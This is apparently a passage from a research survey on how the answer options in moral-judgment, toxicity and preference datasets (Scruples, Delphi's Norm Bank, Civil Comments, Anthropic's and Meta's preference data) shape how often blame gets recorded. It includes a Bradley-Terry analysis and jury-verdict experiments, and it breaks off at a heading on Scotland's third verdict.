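For Social Chemistry 101, workers read everyday situations and wrote "rules of thumb" about them. Each rule combines a judgment with an action, such as "it's rude" with "running the blender at 5am". The 104,000 situations came from r/AmItheAsshole, a confessions forum, the advice column Dear Abby and a collection of short stories. Workers wrote 292,000 rules and labeled them on twelve attributes, one of which has the values good, bad and discretionary, meaning that the decision is up to the person.

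The dataset has nearly three rules per situation, so it can include two sides of a conflict. For the sisters, one worker might write that it's good to help family in an emergency, and another that it's okay to refuse an errand. But neither has to decide whether the narrator was to blame, which depends on her reasons and on how the rules weigh against each other. The "discretionary" label also differs from the forum's no-fault verdict, because it marks only the person who acts as blameless and records no judgment of anyone else.

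Each story in Moral Stories has seven sentences. The first is a norm from Social Chemistry 101, and workers wrote the other six: a situation, an intention, an action that follows the norm, an action that breaks it, and a consequence of each action. Because the instructions required one moral and one immoral action per story, half of all the actions in the dataset are immoral.

If the norm were that sisters should help each other in an emergency, the refusal would have to be labeled the immoral action. That label could be correct, since a writer could invent a situation where refusing is plainly wrong. But the format has no way to represent someone who breaks a norm for a good reason. A model can learn from it that breaking a norm is wrong, but not when breaking one is justified.

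### From four sources to three classes

Delphi predicts how people would judge a short description of an everyday act. Jiang and colleagues trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a compilation of about 1.7 million examples. Most of these pair an act with one of three classes, positive, discretionary or negative, and with a short text such as "it's rude". The sources had asked different questions, so the team had to translate their labels:

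- In Social Chemistry 101 the three classes already existed. It supplies 83% of these examples.
- The short ETHICS scenarios had two labels. "I used the food with permission", which the original workers would have put under "not clearly wrong", becomes "It's good".
- Moral and immoral actions from Moral Stories become good and bad.
- The Social Bias Inference Corpus is a collection of social media posts labelled for offensiveness and prejudice. Posting an offensive or lewd remark becomes bad, and posting any other remark in the corpus becomes good.

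Only Social Chemistry 101 can supply the Norm Bank's discretionary class, so eating toast would be labeled "discretionary" if it came from that dataset and "good" if it came from ETHICS. The ETHICS label "not clearly wrong" has changed the most. Writers only had to avoid describing a clearly wrong act, the GPT-3 prompt described these examples as "not wrong", and the Norm Bank labels them "good".

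Jiang and colleagues did not use the five forum verdicts for these three classes, although many of the situations come from the forum. They used only the paired actions from Scruples, in a separate task that compares two actions.

Another 478,000 examples are statements to accept or reject. The team took rules from Social Chemistry 101 and automatically reversed their judgments. "It's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend" gets a yes, and the same sentence with "wrong" in place of "okay" gets "No, it's ok". Examples like the second train a model to reject an accusation, which none of the verdict formats above does.

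Jiang and colleagues found that Delphi was right 80.4% of the time when scored on all three classes, and 93.5% of the time when they merged positive and discretionary. About two thirds of the errors in the first test were therefore confusions between those two classes. The team considers the boundary between them blurred, since an act like eating apples is good but has little moral merit. The merged score is more relevant to a study of blame because it measures how well Delphi separates bad acts from the rest.

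In the same test, a baseline that always gave the most common answer was right 40.6% of the time with three classes and 66.1% with two. The merged class must be the larger of the two, so about 34% of the acts are negative. That share is lower than in ETHICS or Moral Stories, whose builders fixed it at about half.

| Dataset | Question | Categories | Selection and counting | Built-in assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
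| Scruples, stories | Who was in the wrong? | Author, other, everyone, no one, more information needed | One vote per comment; most votes wins, counts kept | A vote about blame is a vote about breaking a norm |
| Scruples, pairs | Which action is less ethical? | First, second | Random pairs; five vetted workers | One action is always worse |
| ETHICS, short | Was this clearly wrong? | Wrong, not wrong | At least four of five workers agree | The text contains everything relevant |
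| ETHICS, long | Was the narrator in the wrong? | Wrong, not wrong | At least 100 upvotes, 95% on one side; labels balanced | Contested stories have no correct label |
| Social Chemistry 101 | What rule applies here? | Good, discretionary, bad, plus free text | Several rules per situation | Acts can be judged apart from the people involved |
| Moral Stories | What would follow or break this norm? | Moral, immoral | One action of each kind per story | Breaking the norm is wrong |
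| Commonsense Norm Bank | Is this act acceptable? | Positive, discretionary, negative | Labels converted from four sources | Answers to different questions are interchangeable |

Of the seven, only the stories in Scruples let an annotator judge everyone involved and find nobody at fault. The labels "not wrong", "discretionary" and "moral" each describe one person's act, so an annotator can use them to clear the sister who refused but not to record whether the sister who asked had done anything wrong.

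### The dispute over Delphi

Delphi, which let the public type in a situation and read its judgment, drew criticism soon after its release in 2021. Talat, Blix and colleagues examined the system and its training data in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021). In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), they extended their argument to the task of predicting moral judgments in general, including the work on ETHICS. Delphi's builders took a position on several of the disputed points in a revised account, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025).

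Delphi's answer to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "It's bad", and its answer to drinking coffee as a Mormon was "you shouldn't". Talat and colleagues object that the first case is about health and the second about a religious rule, and that a single label makes both look like moral judgments. The negative class therefore mixes blame with advice.

In the 2025 article, Jiang and colleagues defend a broad approach that deliberately includes both moral norms and social conventions, citing work in moral psychology which holds that no coherent line separates the two. This reasonably justifies including rudeness, which can deserve blame even when nothing else is at stake. It doesn't justify the article's soy milk example, because someone who ignores their own allergy breaks no convention and wrongs nobody else.

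A deeper disagreement is about whether a prediction is a moral judgment. Delphi's builders say its predictions describe what people think. Talat and colleagues reply that a system which answers "it's wrong" has issued a moral judgment, whatever its makers intended, and that the difference matters most when annotators disagree. Someone describing opinion expects conflicting answers and can report them all, but diverse data stops being an advantage when the task is to say what is wrong, because no one can endorse both sides of a contradiction.

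Talat and colleagues also question whether a crowd can settle a moral matter. The classic success of crowd judgment was a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess came very close to a weight that anyone could check. They argue that moral questions have no answer that can be measured this way and that the majority has often been wrong, citing present-day prejudice against Roma people in Europe and past defences of slavery. Societies corrected some of these views through argument, which a model that returns the average opinion does not allow.

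Jiang and colleagues draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed finding shared moral principles by collecting many people's judgments of many cases and looking for patterns. Rawls later added that general principles of justice should correct those patterns where they reflect prejudice. In their 2025 article, Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as the first half of this method and test adding the second half through either extra training data on social justice or explicit moral rules. They also narrow their claim to predicting the judgments of US participants, and note that the annotators were mostly educated and white and that publishing the data doesn't mean endorsing its judgments.

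The narrower claim answers the objection about the ox, because a survey can check what a particular group of Americans thinks. But Delphi's answers leave out that qualification. The label set contains only verdicts, such as "It's wrong", and no reports, such as "Most of our annotators would call this wrong". Delphi's builders have also used it to steer a story generator towards kinder plots and to detect hate speech, and in both cases its judgments serve as standards. On this point Talat and colleagues have the stronger argument.

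Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi for bias with about 8,000 statements that some group has a human right, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted any disagreement as bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them. When the statements said that people *should* have the right, disagreement fell to 0.2%. Some of the answers counted as bias may therefore have been descriptions of an unjust world, and a plain "no" doesn't show whether an answer is a description or a prejudiced judgment.

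Talat and colleagues also point out that the descriptions have little context, and that people choose differently when they face a dilemma in virtual reality instead of on the page. Delphi can adjust to context when the description includes it. It judged that ignoring a friend's phone call is rude, but that doing so after a fight with that friend is reasonable. If the description doesn't mention whether there was a fight, however, Delphi can't indicate that the verdict depends on it, because none of its three classes means that more information is needed.

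### Choices, expectations and impossible acts

Some datasets are less directly about blame. MoralChoice, a test for language models, describes a situation and two possible actions, and the model picks one. In the sisters' case, it would have to either buy the pill or refuse. The model makes this choice before anything has happened, and a preference for buying the pill doesn't imply that a sister who refuses deserves blame. People often think one option is better without blaming someone who takes the other.

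NormBank, which is unrelated to Delphi's Norm Bank, labels behaviour in a given setting as expected, okay or unexpected. The middle label is neutral, but "unexpected" doesn't mean wrong. Singing in a library is unexpected and might annoy people, but giving a stranger a thousand dollars is unexpected too. Converting "unexpected" into "wrong", in the way that Jiang and colleagues converted other labels, would add blame that the annotators never expressed.

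In NormLens, annotators judge actions in pictured scenes and can answer "not possible" in addition to the usual moral answers. Without that option, an annotator shown a desert and asked about swimming there would have to call it either acceptable or wrong. The extra answer keeps such cases out of the moral categories without implying that everyone behaved well, much as "more information needed" does for stories with missing facts.

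Studies from the past two years use different label sets. The two by Sachdeva and van Nuenen keep the forum's "no one at fault" label. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* keeps it for only some cases. For others it offers "good", "wrong" and "acceptable", which resemble Delphi's classes and also judge a single act. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models. They are concerned that such tests mostly check whether a model matches human judgments on carefully chosen scenarios. If those judgments came from a label set without a no-fault option, a model can match them perfectly without showing whether it can recognise a conflict in which nobody did wrong.

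### One forum, several rates of blame

Many researchers have built datasets from r/AmItheAsshole, and these show how much the rate of blame can vary within a single source. Botzer and colleagues' corpus of 1,260,818 comments contains 91,903 votes for "no one at fault", or 7.3%, close to the 8.9% in Scruples. Zhou and colleagues (2021) kept only posts with one of the two main verdicts. Of their 22,795 posts, 40.3% have a verdict that the poster is at fault.

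The share of verdicts against the narrator is about 20% in the forum bot's records from 2022 and 2023, 34.6% in Scruples, 40.3% in Zhou and colleagues' posts, and about half in the long scenarios of ETHICS. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the Scruples figure is a share of individual judgments while the others are shares of posts, and because forum users' habits may have changed between 2018 and 2023.

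The verdict counts in Scruples and the bot's records allow a rough test of how much the missing categories matter. In Scruples, keeping only "author" and "other" brings the author's share to 35.4%. In the bot's records, the same cut would give at most 22%, since 72% of posts were judged the other party's fault and no more than 20% the author's alone. Zhou and colleagues' rate of 40.3% is higher than both, so dropping the smaller categories can't fully explain it. The choice of posts, or the period they come from, must account for the rest. In ETHICS, balancing alone set the rate, and it would have done so with any number of categories. A team that restored "no one at fault" to its label set but kept balancing its data would still teach a model that narrators are at fault far more often than the forum judges them to be.

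## Label sets in toxicity and preference datasets

A commenter on the sisters' story might write, "You're a horrible sister." In a moral judgment dataset, this comment would count as a vote against the narrator. An annotator for a toxicity dataset would instead judge the comment, and might blame its writer for insulting the narrator. If a chatbot had written the sentence, an annotator for a preference dataset would compare it with another reply and pick the better one.

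Toxicity and preference labels are judgments of texts, but both can affect how readily a model blames people. A toxicity label can imply that the speaker did something wrong. Replies that blame someone often sound rude, so training a chatbot to avoid toxic replies may also make it reluctant to blame anyone. A preference label can reward a reply that blames or excuses someone, as in the earlier example of the better-written criticism.

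### Four ways to label toxic language

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes Civil Comments, a dataset of 1.8 million online comments from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Raters chose from "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic". According to Jigsaw's slides, hosted by Data Council, they were asked whether a comment was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make them leave a discussion. The question is about a comment's effect on readers, not the writer's intentions. "You're a horrible sister" would probably count as toxic even if the commenter was right to blame her.

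The "Hard to Say" option lets a rater abstain, but the published score doesn't record the abstention. According to *Which one is more toxic?* (2022), the score is the fraction of raters who thought a comment was toxic, and the cutoff is 0.5. Suppose four raters out of ten find a comment toxic, three find it hard to say and three find it not toxic. The score is 0.4, so the comment counts as not toxic. Leaving out the three unsure raters would raise the score to 4/7, or 0.57, and the comment would count as toxic.

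*Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) aims to separate hate speech from language that is merely offensive. Its definition of hate speech covers language that conveys hatred of a particular group, as well as language meant to demean, humiliate or insult people who belong to that group. The definition includes intent, which brings the label closer to blame. At least three crowd workers labelled each tweet "hate speech", "offensive but not hate speech" or "neither". The dataset uses the majority label and omits tweets without one.

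By majority vote, the workers labeled 5% of the 24,802 tweets hate speech, 76% offensive language and 16.6% neither. The share of offensive tweets is high partly because the team collected tweets by searching for words from an online list of hate speech terms. Anyone who reduces the data to two labels has to merge the middle category, "offensive", with one of the others. Merging it with hate speech labels 81% of the tweets toxic, while merging it with "neither" leaves 5% labeled hateful.

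The workers also blamed the wrong people in some cases. They coded as hate speech a tweet in which someone asked why nobody was boycotting the "racist" name of the Redskins, an American football team. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the workers skimmed the tweet and reacted to the slur in the team's name. The workers also tended to treat racist and homophobic terms as hateful but sexist terms as only offensive, so their threshold for hate speech depended on the group under attack.

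*Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019) describes OLID, a dataset of 14,100 tweets labelled in up to three steps. Annotators first decided whether a tweet was offensive. If so, they decided whether it contained a targeted insult or threat, and if it did, whether the target was an individual, a group or something else, such as an organisation or event. Any tweet containing profanity counts as offensive, even an untargeted complaint about the worst experience of someone's life.

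Of the 4,640 offensive tweets in OLID, 551 had no target. Counting only targeted insults and threats would lower the offensive share of the dataset from 32.9% to 29.0%. The change is small, but it removes the tweets whose "offensive" label is the weakest evidence that the speaker wronged anyone. Zampieri and colleagues chose search terms that kept the offensive share near 30%, so neither figure measures how common offensive tweets are on Twitter.

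Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) asked three annotators to label each post in *HateXplain* as hateful, offensive or normal and to name the groups it targeted. For posts that most annotators found hateful or offensive, annotators also highlighted the words that justified the label. All three annotators chose different labels for 919 of the 20,148 posts, which the team marked "Undecided" and left out of its analysis.

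Each of the 919 excluded posts has one vote for hateful, one for offensive and one for normal. If the builders had merged hateful and offensive before counting the votes, all of these posts would have had a two-to-one majority for toxic, and the toxic share of the dataset would have been 61.2%. Excluding the posts and merging the labels afterwards gives 59.4%. Mathew and colleagues merge the two labels when they measure bias against particular groups, so the order of these steps affects a calculation used in practice.

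### What falls into "not toxic"

Language researchers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. A person who asserts that Jews are born greedy uses the stereotype, whereas someone who traces it to medieval prejudice only mentions it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues point out in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) that people who oppose hateful claims often have to repeat them. In their tests, GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's best models, classified about 9% of such replies as hate speech.

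HateCheck, a set of test sentences for hate speech detectors, labels these replies "non-hateful". *Checking HateCheck* (2022) lists 173 such sentences that quote hate to denounce it and 141 that denounce it without quoting it in full. Sentences such as "I love [IDENTITY]" and a complaint about cauliflower have the same label. The label shows that the speaker isn't being hateful, but it doesn't record that some of the sentences accuse somebody else.

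Counter-speech is harder to label when it is itself abusive. In one of Davidson and colleagues' examples, a Twitter user attacks another person's racism with a homophobic slur. Someone might excuse the slur if they judged the user's motive rather than the words.

The Contextual Abuse Dataset (CAD) contains about 25,000 Reddit comments, which annotators read along with the rest of the conversation. *Graphically Speaking* (2025) lists CAD's six categories: abuse directed at an identity, an affiliation or a person, and non-abusive neutral text, counter-speech and non-hateful slurs. According to *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025), CAD treats counter-speech as non-abusive even though it might contain hateful content. That paper's own taxonomy would class a hateful answer to abuse as abusive too, for instance when both sides insult each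 other in an argument about a war. Unlike CAD's rule, it doesn't allow provocation to count as a justification.

Researchers who reuse CAD often merge or drop some of its categories. *Meta learning with language models* (2023) reports that 79.8% of entries are neutral, 0.8% are counter-speech and 0.5% are non-hateful slurs. The paper's two-category version of the dataset excludes the non-hateful slurs and combines counter-speech with neutral text. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) keeps both counter-speech and non-hateful slurs but merges them with neutral text as negative examples. In the full dataset, these two categories would make up only 1.6% of the merged class, so a classifier could do well on that class without learning to recognise either.

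The label "not hate" can cover comments that most people would blame someone for making. *Learning from the Worst* (2020) lists aggressive personal insults as a type of "not hate" because they target an individual rather than a protected group. Under that schema, "You're a horrible sister" would be labeled "not hate". Converting that label to "not toxic" or "acceptable" would therefore excuse the commenter, even though the annotators had not been asked whether the comment was toxic or acceptable.

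Reclaimed slurs are slurs that members of the targeted group use among themselves, often with pride or affection. *HateCheck* (2020) labels its reclaimed uses non-hateful, and its builders' acquaintances from the groups concerned judged every example valid and realistic. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) found much less agreement about real posts. They asked Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women to label 100 texts containing a slur against their own group, with six to nine annotators per slur. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level, no question scored above 0.33.

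In one study, annotators decided twice whether a moderation system should report each text as hate speech, once assuming that the author belonged to the group the text was about and once assuming that the author did not. The same words can therefore receive two different labels. Most datasets ask for only one answer per text, so each annotator has to guess who is speaking.

### Collecting opinions or applying a rule

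Two annotators may disagree about a tweet because one misread the instructions or because they have different views about what is hateful. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) argues that dataset builders should decide in advance which kind of disagreement they want to record. Under the descriptive paradigm, annotators give their own opinions, and the dataset works like a survey. Under the prescriptive paradigm, they apply one written rule, whether or not they agree with it.

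How a builder should treat disagreement between annotators depends on whether the dataset surveys their opinions or has them apply a shared rule. In a survey, a majority vote discards the minority views that the survey was supposed to collect. When everyone is applying the same rule, disagreement points to an annotator's mistake or a gap in the rule, and the builder can correct the label or rewrite the instructions. Many datasets follow neither approach consistently, because their builders let annotators use their own judgment and then reduce the answers to one label.

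Röttger and colleagues tested the difference with 200 tweets from Davidson and colleagues' dataset and three groups of 20 annotators. One group said whether they personally felt each tweet was hateful. Another applied detailed guidelines, and a control group received only a short definition of hate speech.

| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
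| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. The short definition did not improve agreement over personal opinion, which suggests that annotators given only a definition still use their own threshold for hatefulness. Davidson and colleagues gave their workers a definition and one explanatory paragraph, so their labels probably also reflect many personal thresholds.

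The figures do not show whether detailed guidelines made annotators stricter or more lenient. A rule that counts every slur as hate and a rule that excuses every quotation could both produce high agreement but very different rates of blame. Written rules are useful because other people can read them and object to them.

Some newer datasets include each annotator's label. For one of them, Pachinger, Planitzer and colleagues (2025) had annotators relabel 1,983 comments from an earlier Jigsaw dataset. They found that five annotations per comment were enough to capture meaningful patterns of disagreement and helped separate real disagreement from error.

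Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, go further in the prescriptive direction by writing a long rulebook for each category and having language models apply it. The harassment rulebook is more than 300 lines long. When three people applied the rulebook for non-violent crime, they were not unanimous on 301 of every 1,000 conversations. Three models using the same rulebook were not unanimous on 84. For harassment the difference was small, with 43 for people and 38 for models.

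Their rulebooks also define separate labels for intent and content. A user who asks a chatbot to write a defamatory message about a colleague shows harmful intent even if the chatbot refuses. A user who asks for a summary of an online discussion may have no such intent, even if the summary repeats harassment from it. The intent label concerns what the user was trying to do, which is closer to blame, while the content label concerns only the text. A single label for the whole exchange can't distinguish a malicious user from an innocent one who received a harmful reply.

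### Recent toxicity schemas and abstention

ToxiREX (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), a dataset of Reddit conversations in six languages, has labels for the commenter's attitudes as well as the text. Annotators first decided whether a comment might be toxic and whether it argued against the previous comment. They could then mark it as toxic only because of its wording, such as name-calling. If they found a toxic implication, they described it and judged how far the commenter believed it or wanted it to be true.

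In one conversation, a user asks why Ukrainian refugees think it is acceptable to protest in Poland. The annotators recorded that the user believes the refugees are behaving badly but does not want them to behave that way. People make inferences like these about someone's mind when deciding whether to blame them. The last comment accuses the user of not caring about human rights and perhaps being homophobic. The annotators recorded a negative implication there too, so the schema treats an accusation as possible toxicity whether or not it is fair.

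Several recent schemas have little room for recording doubt. *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (2026) uses tweets with only two labels, reclaimed and not reclaimed. "Not reclaimed" could cover a hateful slur, a quotation or an unclear case. For *POLY-GUARD*, a test for systems that filter chatbot conversations, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) extracted over 1,000 rules from more than 150 safety policies. They had language models write examples that break a rule, then write a safe counterpart on the same topic. Because each example is written to fit its label, no annotator could be unsure, and, as in Moral Stories, the pairing determines the share of bad examples.

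An older set of instructions for labelling chatbot replies, *Full Instructions*, offers two kinds of uncertain answer. Annotators are asked whether a comment is offensive to anyone, intentionally or not, and can choose "Yes", "Maybe", "No" or "Not Sure". "Maybe" leads to the same follow-up question about targets as "Yes", so it works as a middle category, while "Not Sure" is an abstention. Qwen3Guard, a family of safety classifiers from 2025, has a middle category called "controversial" but no label for doubt about the facts.

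| Dataset or schema | Main answers | What an unsure annotator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | Hate, offensive, neither | No option listed |
| Civil Comments | Very toxic, toxic, not toxic | Choose "Hard to Say" |
| OLID | Offensive or not, then type and target | No option described |
| HateXplain | Hateful, offensive, normal | No option described; three-way splits become "Undecided" |
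| Chance and colleagues | Questions about reclamation, target and reporting | Leave an answer blank |
| ToxiREX | Possibly toxic or not, then the implication | Mark the type of implication as unclear or none |
| Berlin and Swanda | Intent yes or no, content yes or no | No separate option |

Annotators can abstain for reasons that don't imply the speaker was innocent. Chance and colleagues told annotators to leave an answer blank only if they could not choose one. For the slur against women, 11.7% of answers were blank, partly because some posts used the word for an actual dog and partly because one annotator did not want to judge posts that also contained slurs against other groups.

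### Choosing the better text

Jigsaw has also used comparisons to measure toxicity. For a 2021 contest, it asked people to choose the more toxic of two comments, because this is easier than deciding where toxicity begins. Jigsaw warns in its contest description that people often choose at random when neither comment is toxic. The chosen comment is still labeled "more toxic" in the data, just as the request for quiet in Scruples is labeled "less ethical" than the parsley example.

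Anthropic used the same format for its 2022 helpful-harmless dataset. Crowd workers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. They chose the more helpful reply in conversations about everyday tasks and the more harmful one in conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic reversed the latter choices for training. The company mostly left the workers to decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, which fits Röttger and colleagues' descriptive paradigm. The published data don't give the reason for each choice.

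Annotators for Meta's Llama 2 models (2023) also had to choose a reply, but they then rated it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". The last option let them express doubt without withdrawing their choice. Annotators for NVIDIA's HelpSteer dataset instead rated each reply from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, so they could give two bad replies equally low marks. For NVIDIA's 2025 HelpSteer3 preference data, annotators compared replies on a scale from −3 to 3, where 0 means the replies are about the same.

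In PKU-SafeRLHF, from Peking University, annotators choose the more helpful of two replies and, separately, the safer one, and they label each reply as safe or unsafe. An annotator can prefer a frank reply for its helpfulness and a gentler one for its safety. But "unsafe" refers to a list of harms such as insults, privacy violations and help with crime, so a polite reply that unfairly blames the user's sister could count as safe.

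In Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, users vote for one of two anonymous replies or choose "tie" or "both are bad". Only "both are bad" rejects both replies, but the Arena's published ranking code counted it as a tie, giving each model half a win.

### What a comparison can teach a model

Developers often turn such choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. Each reply has a score r, and the chance that people choose reply A over reply B depends on how far A's score is above B's:

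P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

If the scores are equal, each reply has a 50% chance of winning. If A is ahead by 1 point, its chance is 73%. The developer trains a reward model, which reads a prompt and a reply and returns a score, by minimising

loss = −log P(chosen beats rejected).

Training a reward model on preference pairs raises the score of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one. A developer can then train a chatbot to write replies with high scores.

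The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 5 and 4 predict the same choices as scores of −4 and −5, so a comparison cannot establish whether both replies were good or both were bad. It also does not record why people chose one over the other. If the replies contain moral verdicts, the data do not show whether either verdict was warranted.

Suppose the narrator asks a chatbot whether she was wrong to refuse to run an errand for her sister. Reply A tells her that she let her sister down. Reply B tells her that her sister was wrong to ask. The annotator thinks both women acted reasonably, but neither reply says so. The annotator picks B because it is kinder to the person asking.

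| Schema | What she can record | What the data keep |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful-harmless pairs | B is better | B chosen, A rejected |
| Llama 2 | B is negligibly better, or she is unsure | B chosen, with the weakest rating |
| HelpSteer | Both replies are unhelpful | Two low scores |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | B is more helpful, one reply is safer, both are safe | Two choices and two safety labels |
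| Chatbot Arena | Both are bad | A vote that the ranking treated as a tie |

None of these schemas has a field for the annotator's verdict. HelpSteer and Chatbot Arena let her reject both replies, but her answers would also fit two replies that were badly written but morally sound.

Llama 2's "unsure" option has less effect than it may seem to have. Meta tried a version of the loss that requires a larger difference in score when the annotator has a stronger preference:

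loss = −log [1 / (1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)))].

The margin m is 0 for "negligibly better / unsure". For "significantly better", it is 1 in the smaller of the two settings Meta tried. With m = 0, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, so the annotator's doubtful choice of B raises B's score over A's as much as a choice in Anthropic's data would. If the two scores start equal, a "significantly better" rating with m = 1 pushes them apart about 1.5 times as hard.

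Suppose that 100 annotators compare the two replies, all think no one is at fault, and 70 pick B for its kindness. The Bradley-Terry model fits a difference of ln(70/30), or about 0.85 points, in B's favour. In another group of 100, 70 annotators pick B because they blame the sister who made the request, and 30 pick A because they blame the narrator. The fitted difference is again 0.85, so a reward model would learn the same thing from both groups even though only the second group blames anyone.

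Training a chatbot towards B would make it blame the narrator less often and her absent sister more often. If A and B were its only possible replies, it would still blame someone every time. As with the forum's verdicts, whether the chatbot had become less ready to blame would depend on which person a study counted blame against.

Chatbot Arena's half-win rule would not solve the problem either. If all 100 annotators answered "both are bad" and a developer counted each vote as half a win for each answer during training, A and B would receive equal scores. Training would then favor neither accusation over the other, but it would not teach the chatbot to avoid them. Other ways of training on ties may treat the two answers differently.

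A third reply, C, could change the result by saying that both sisters had understandable reasons and that neither is to blame. If 90 of the 100 annotators prefer C to B, C's score is ln(90/10), or about 2.20 points, above B's. The model then predicts that C would beat A about 95% of the time, even though nobody compared those two replies. Preference data can therefore favour a no-fault verdict without a no-fault category, provided that one of the compared replies gives that verdict. In most such datasets the replies come from language models, so annotators will rarely be able to choose a verdict that those models rarely give.

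## Experiments on how answer options change people's blame judgments

Researchers can directly test whether answer options change whom people, including annotators, blame. They show the same case to comparable groups and give each group different options. Most experiments of this kind come from jury research, where the choice of verdicts to offer jurors has long been disputed.

### "Intentionally" and "knowingly"

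In a thought experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, a company chairman starts a programme purely for profit, knowing that it will also harm the environment. Most people say he harmed the environment intentionally. If the programme will help the environment instead, and he cares just as little, most people say he did not help it intentionally. Knobe concluded in *Intention, Intentional Action and Moral Considerations* that moral considerations influence what people count as intentional.

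Guglielmo and Malle disputed this in the six studies of *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?* (2010). People answering a yes-or-no question about intention cannot say that the chairman foresaw the harm but did not aim at it. When they could choose among several descriptions of what he did, they often preferred one such as "knowingly".

This doesn't prove that the people who said "intentionally" had no other way to express their view, because someone may think both words are true of the chairman and pick "knowingly" as the better one. Guerdan and colleagues identified this problem with forced choices. But a researcher who saw only the yes-or-no answers could easily conclude that most people think the chairman wanted to do harm, and the longer list makes that conclusion doubtful.

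Neither question asked how much the chairman was to blame. A person can blame him severely for harm he knowingly caused, so adding "knowingly" to a dataset's labels might change the recorded reasons for blame without changing how often people assign it. Those reasons matter in the theory of blame described earlier, which treats intentional and unintentional harm differently.

### Different verdicts for the same killing

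In 1969 a Michigan jury acquitted Ronald August, a white policeman who had shot a Black nineteen-year-old, Auburey Pollard, at Detroit's Algiers Motel during the 1967 riots. The judge had allowed the jury only two verdicts, innocent or guilty of first-degree murder. Many lawyers believed this restriction had led to the acquittal, although both the prosecution and the defence had objected to it.

The psychologist Neil Vidmar tested the idea by giving simulated jurors a similar shooting case with ambiguous evidence. Some could choose only between the two verdicts available to August's jury, while others could also choose manslaughter or second-degree murder. *Latitude and Severity of Sentencing Options, Race of the Victim* (Kaplan and Simon, 1972) reports his results and adds an experiment in which 307 white students read about a driver who had killed a pedestrian. The percentages for the students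 combine the cases with Black and white victims because the victim's race made little difference.

| Verdicts offered | Acquitted | First-degree murder |
|---|---|---|
| Vidmar: all four | 8% | 8% |
| Vidmar: innocent or first-degree murder | 54% | 46% |
| Kaplan and Simon: all four | 44% | 1% |
| Kaplan and Simon: innocent or manslaughter | 49% | not offered |
| Kaplan and Simon: innocent or second-degree murder | 58% | not offered |
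| Kaplan and Simon: innocent or first-degree murder | 76% | 24% |

With all four verdicts available, 84% of Vidmar's jurors chose one of the two in the middle. When those two were removed, first-degree convictions rose from 8% to 46% and acquittals rose from 8% to 54%, so the overall conviction rate fell from 92% to 46%. Whether the shorter list made jurors readier to blame therefore depends on whether blame is measured by the number of convictions or by their severity.

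This result could occur even if no one changed their mind about the shooting. The 84% who lost their preferred verdict could split in any proportion among the remaining verdicts, so anywhere from 8% to 92% of people could choose first-degree murder.

Kaplan and Simon's experiment helps explain why so many people choose acquittal. They told the students only the sentences attached to the crimes, not the legal definitions. The sentences ranged from one to five years for manslaughter and from 25 years to life for first-degree murder. When only one guilty verdict was available, students acquitted more often if it carried a heavier penalty. This fits the cost formula introduced earlier, because a longer sentence makes a false conviction more harmful and so raises the probability of guilt that a juror should require.

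The effect of the verdict options also depended on the strength of the evidence. In one version, the driver had a bad record, was drunk and ran a red light. When the only guilty verdict was first-degree murder, 9 of the 21 students who read that version acquitted him, but none of the 18 who could convict him of manslaughter acquitted him. When the evidence was weak, about 94% acquitted him and the verdict options made no significant difference. A dataset of obvious cases might therefore show little effect of its label set, even if the effect on disputed cases is large.

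The label "innocent" is also misleading for those nine students' answers. A student who thought a drunk driver was guilty of manslaughter but not murder had no better option. The same could happen with toxicity labels. If Davidson and colleagues had offered their workers only "hate speech" and "neither", a worker who saw an ordinary insult would have had to either exaggerate it or ignore it.

Other experiments suggest that adding an option can change how people compare the existing ones. *Context-Dependence in Legal Decision Making* (Kelman, Rottenstreich and Tversky, 1996) reports five experiments on legal decisions. One finding was that people evaluated the same option more favourably when it was in the middle of the list than when it was at one end. This would not happen if people's opinions were fixed, because they would rank two options the same way with or without a third.

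In the story of the sister who refused to buy the contraceptive, "slightly at fault" is the harsher answer if the only alternative is "not at fault". Adding "seriously at fault" makes it the middle option. If the finding carries over, some annotators who would have judged the narrator not at fault will now judge her slightly at fault, even if nobody chooses the new category.

### Scotland's third verdict

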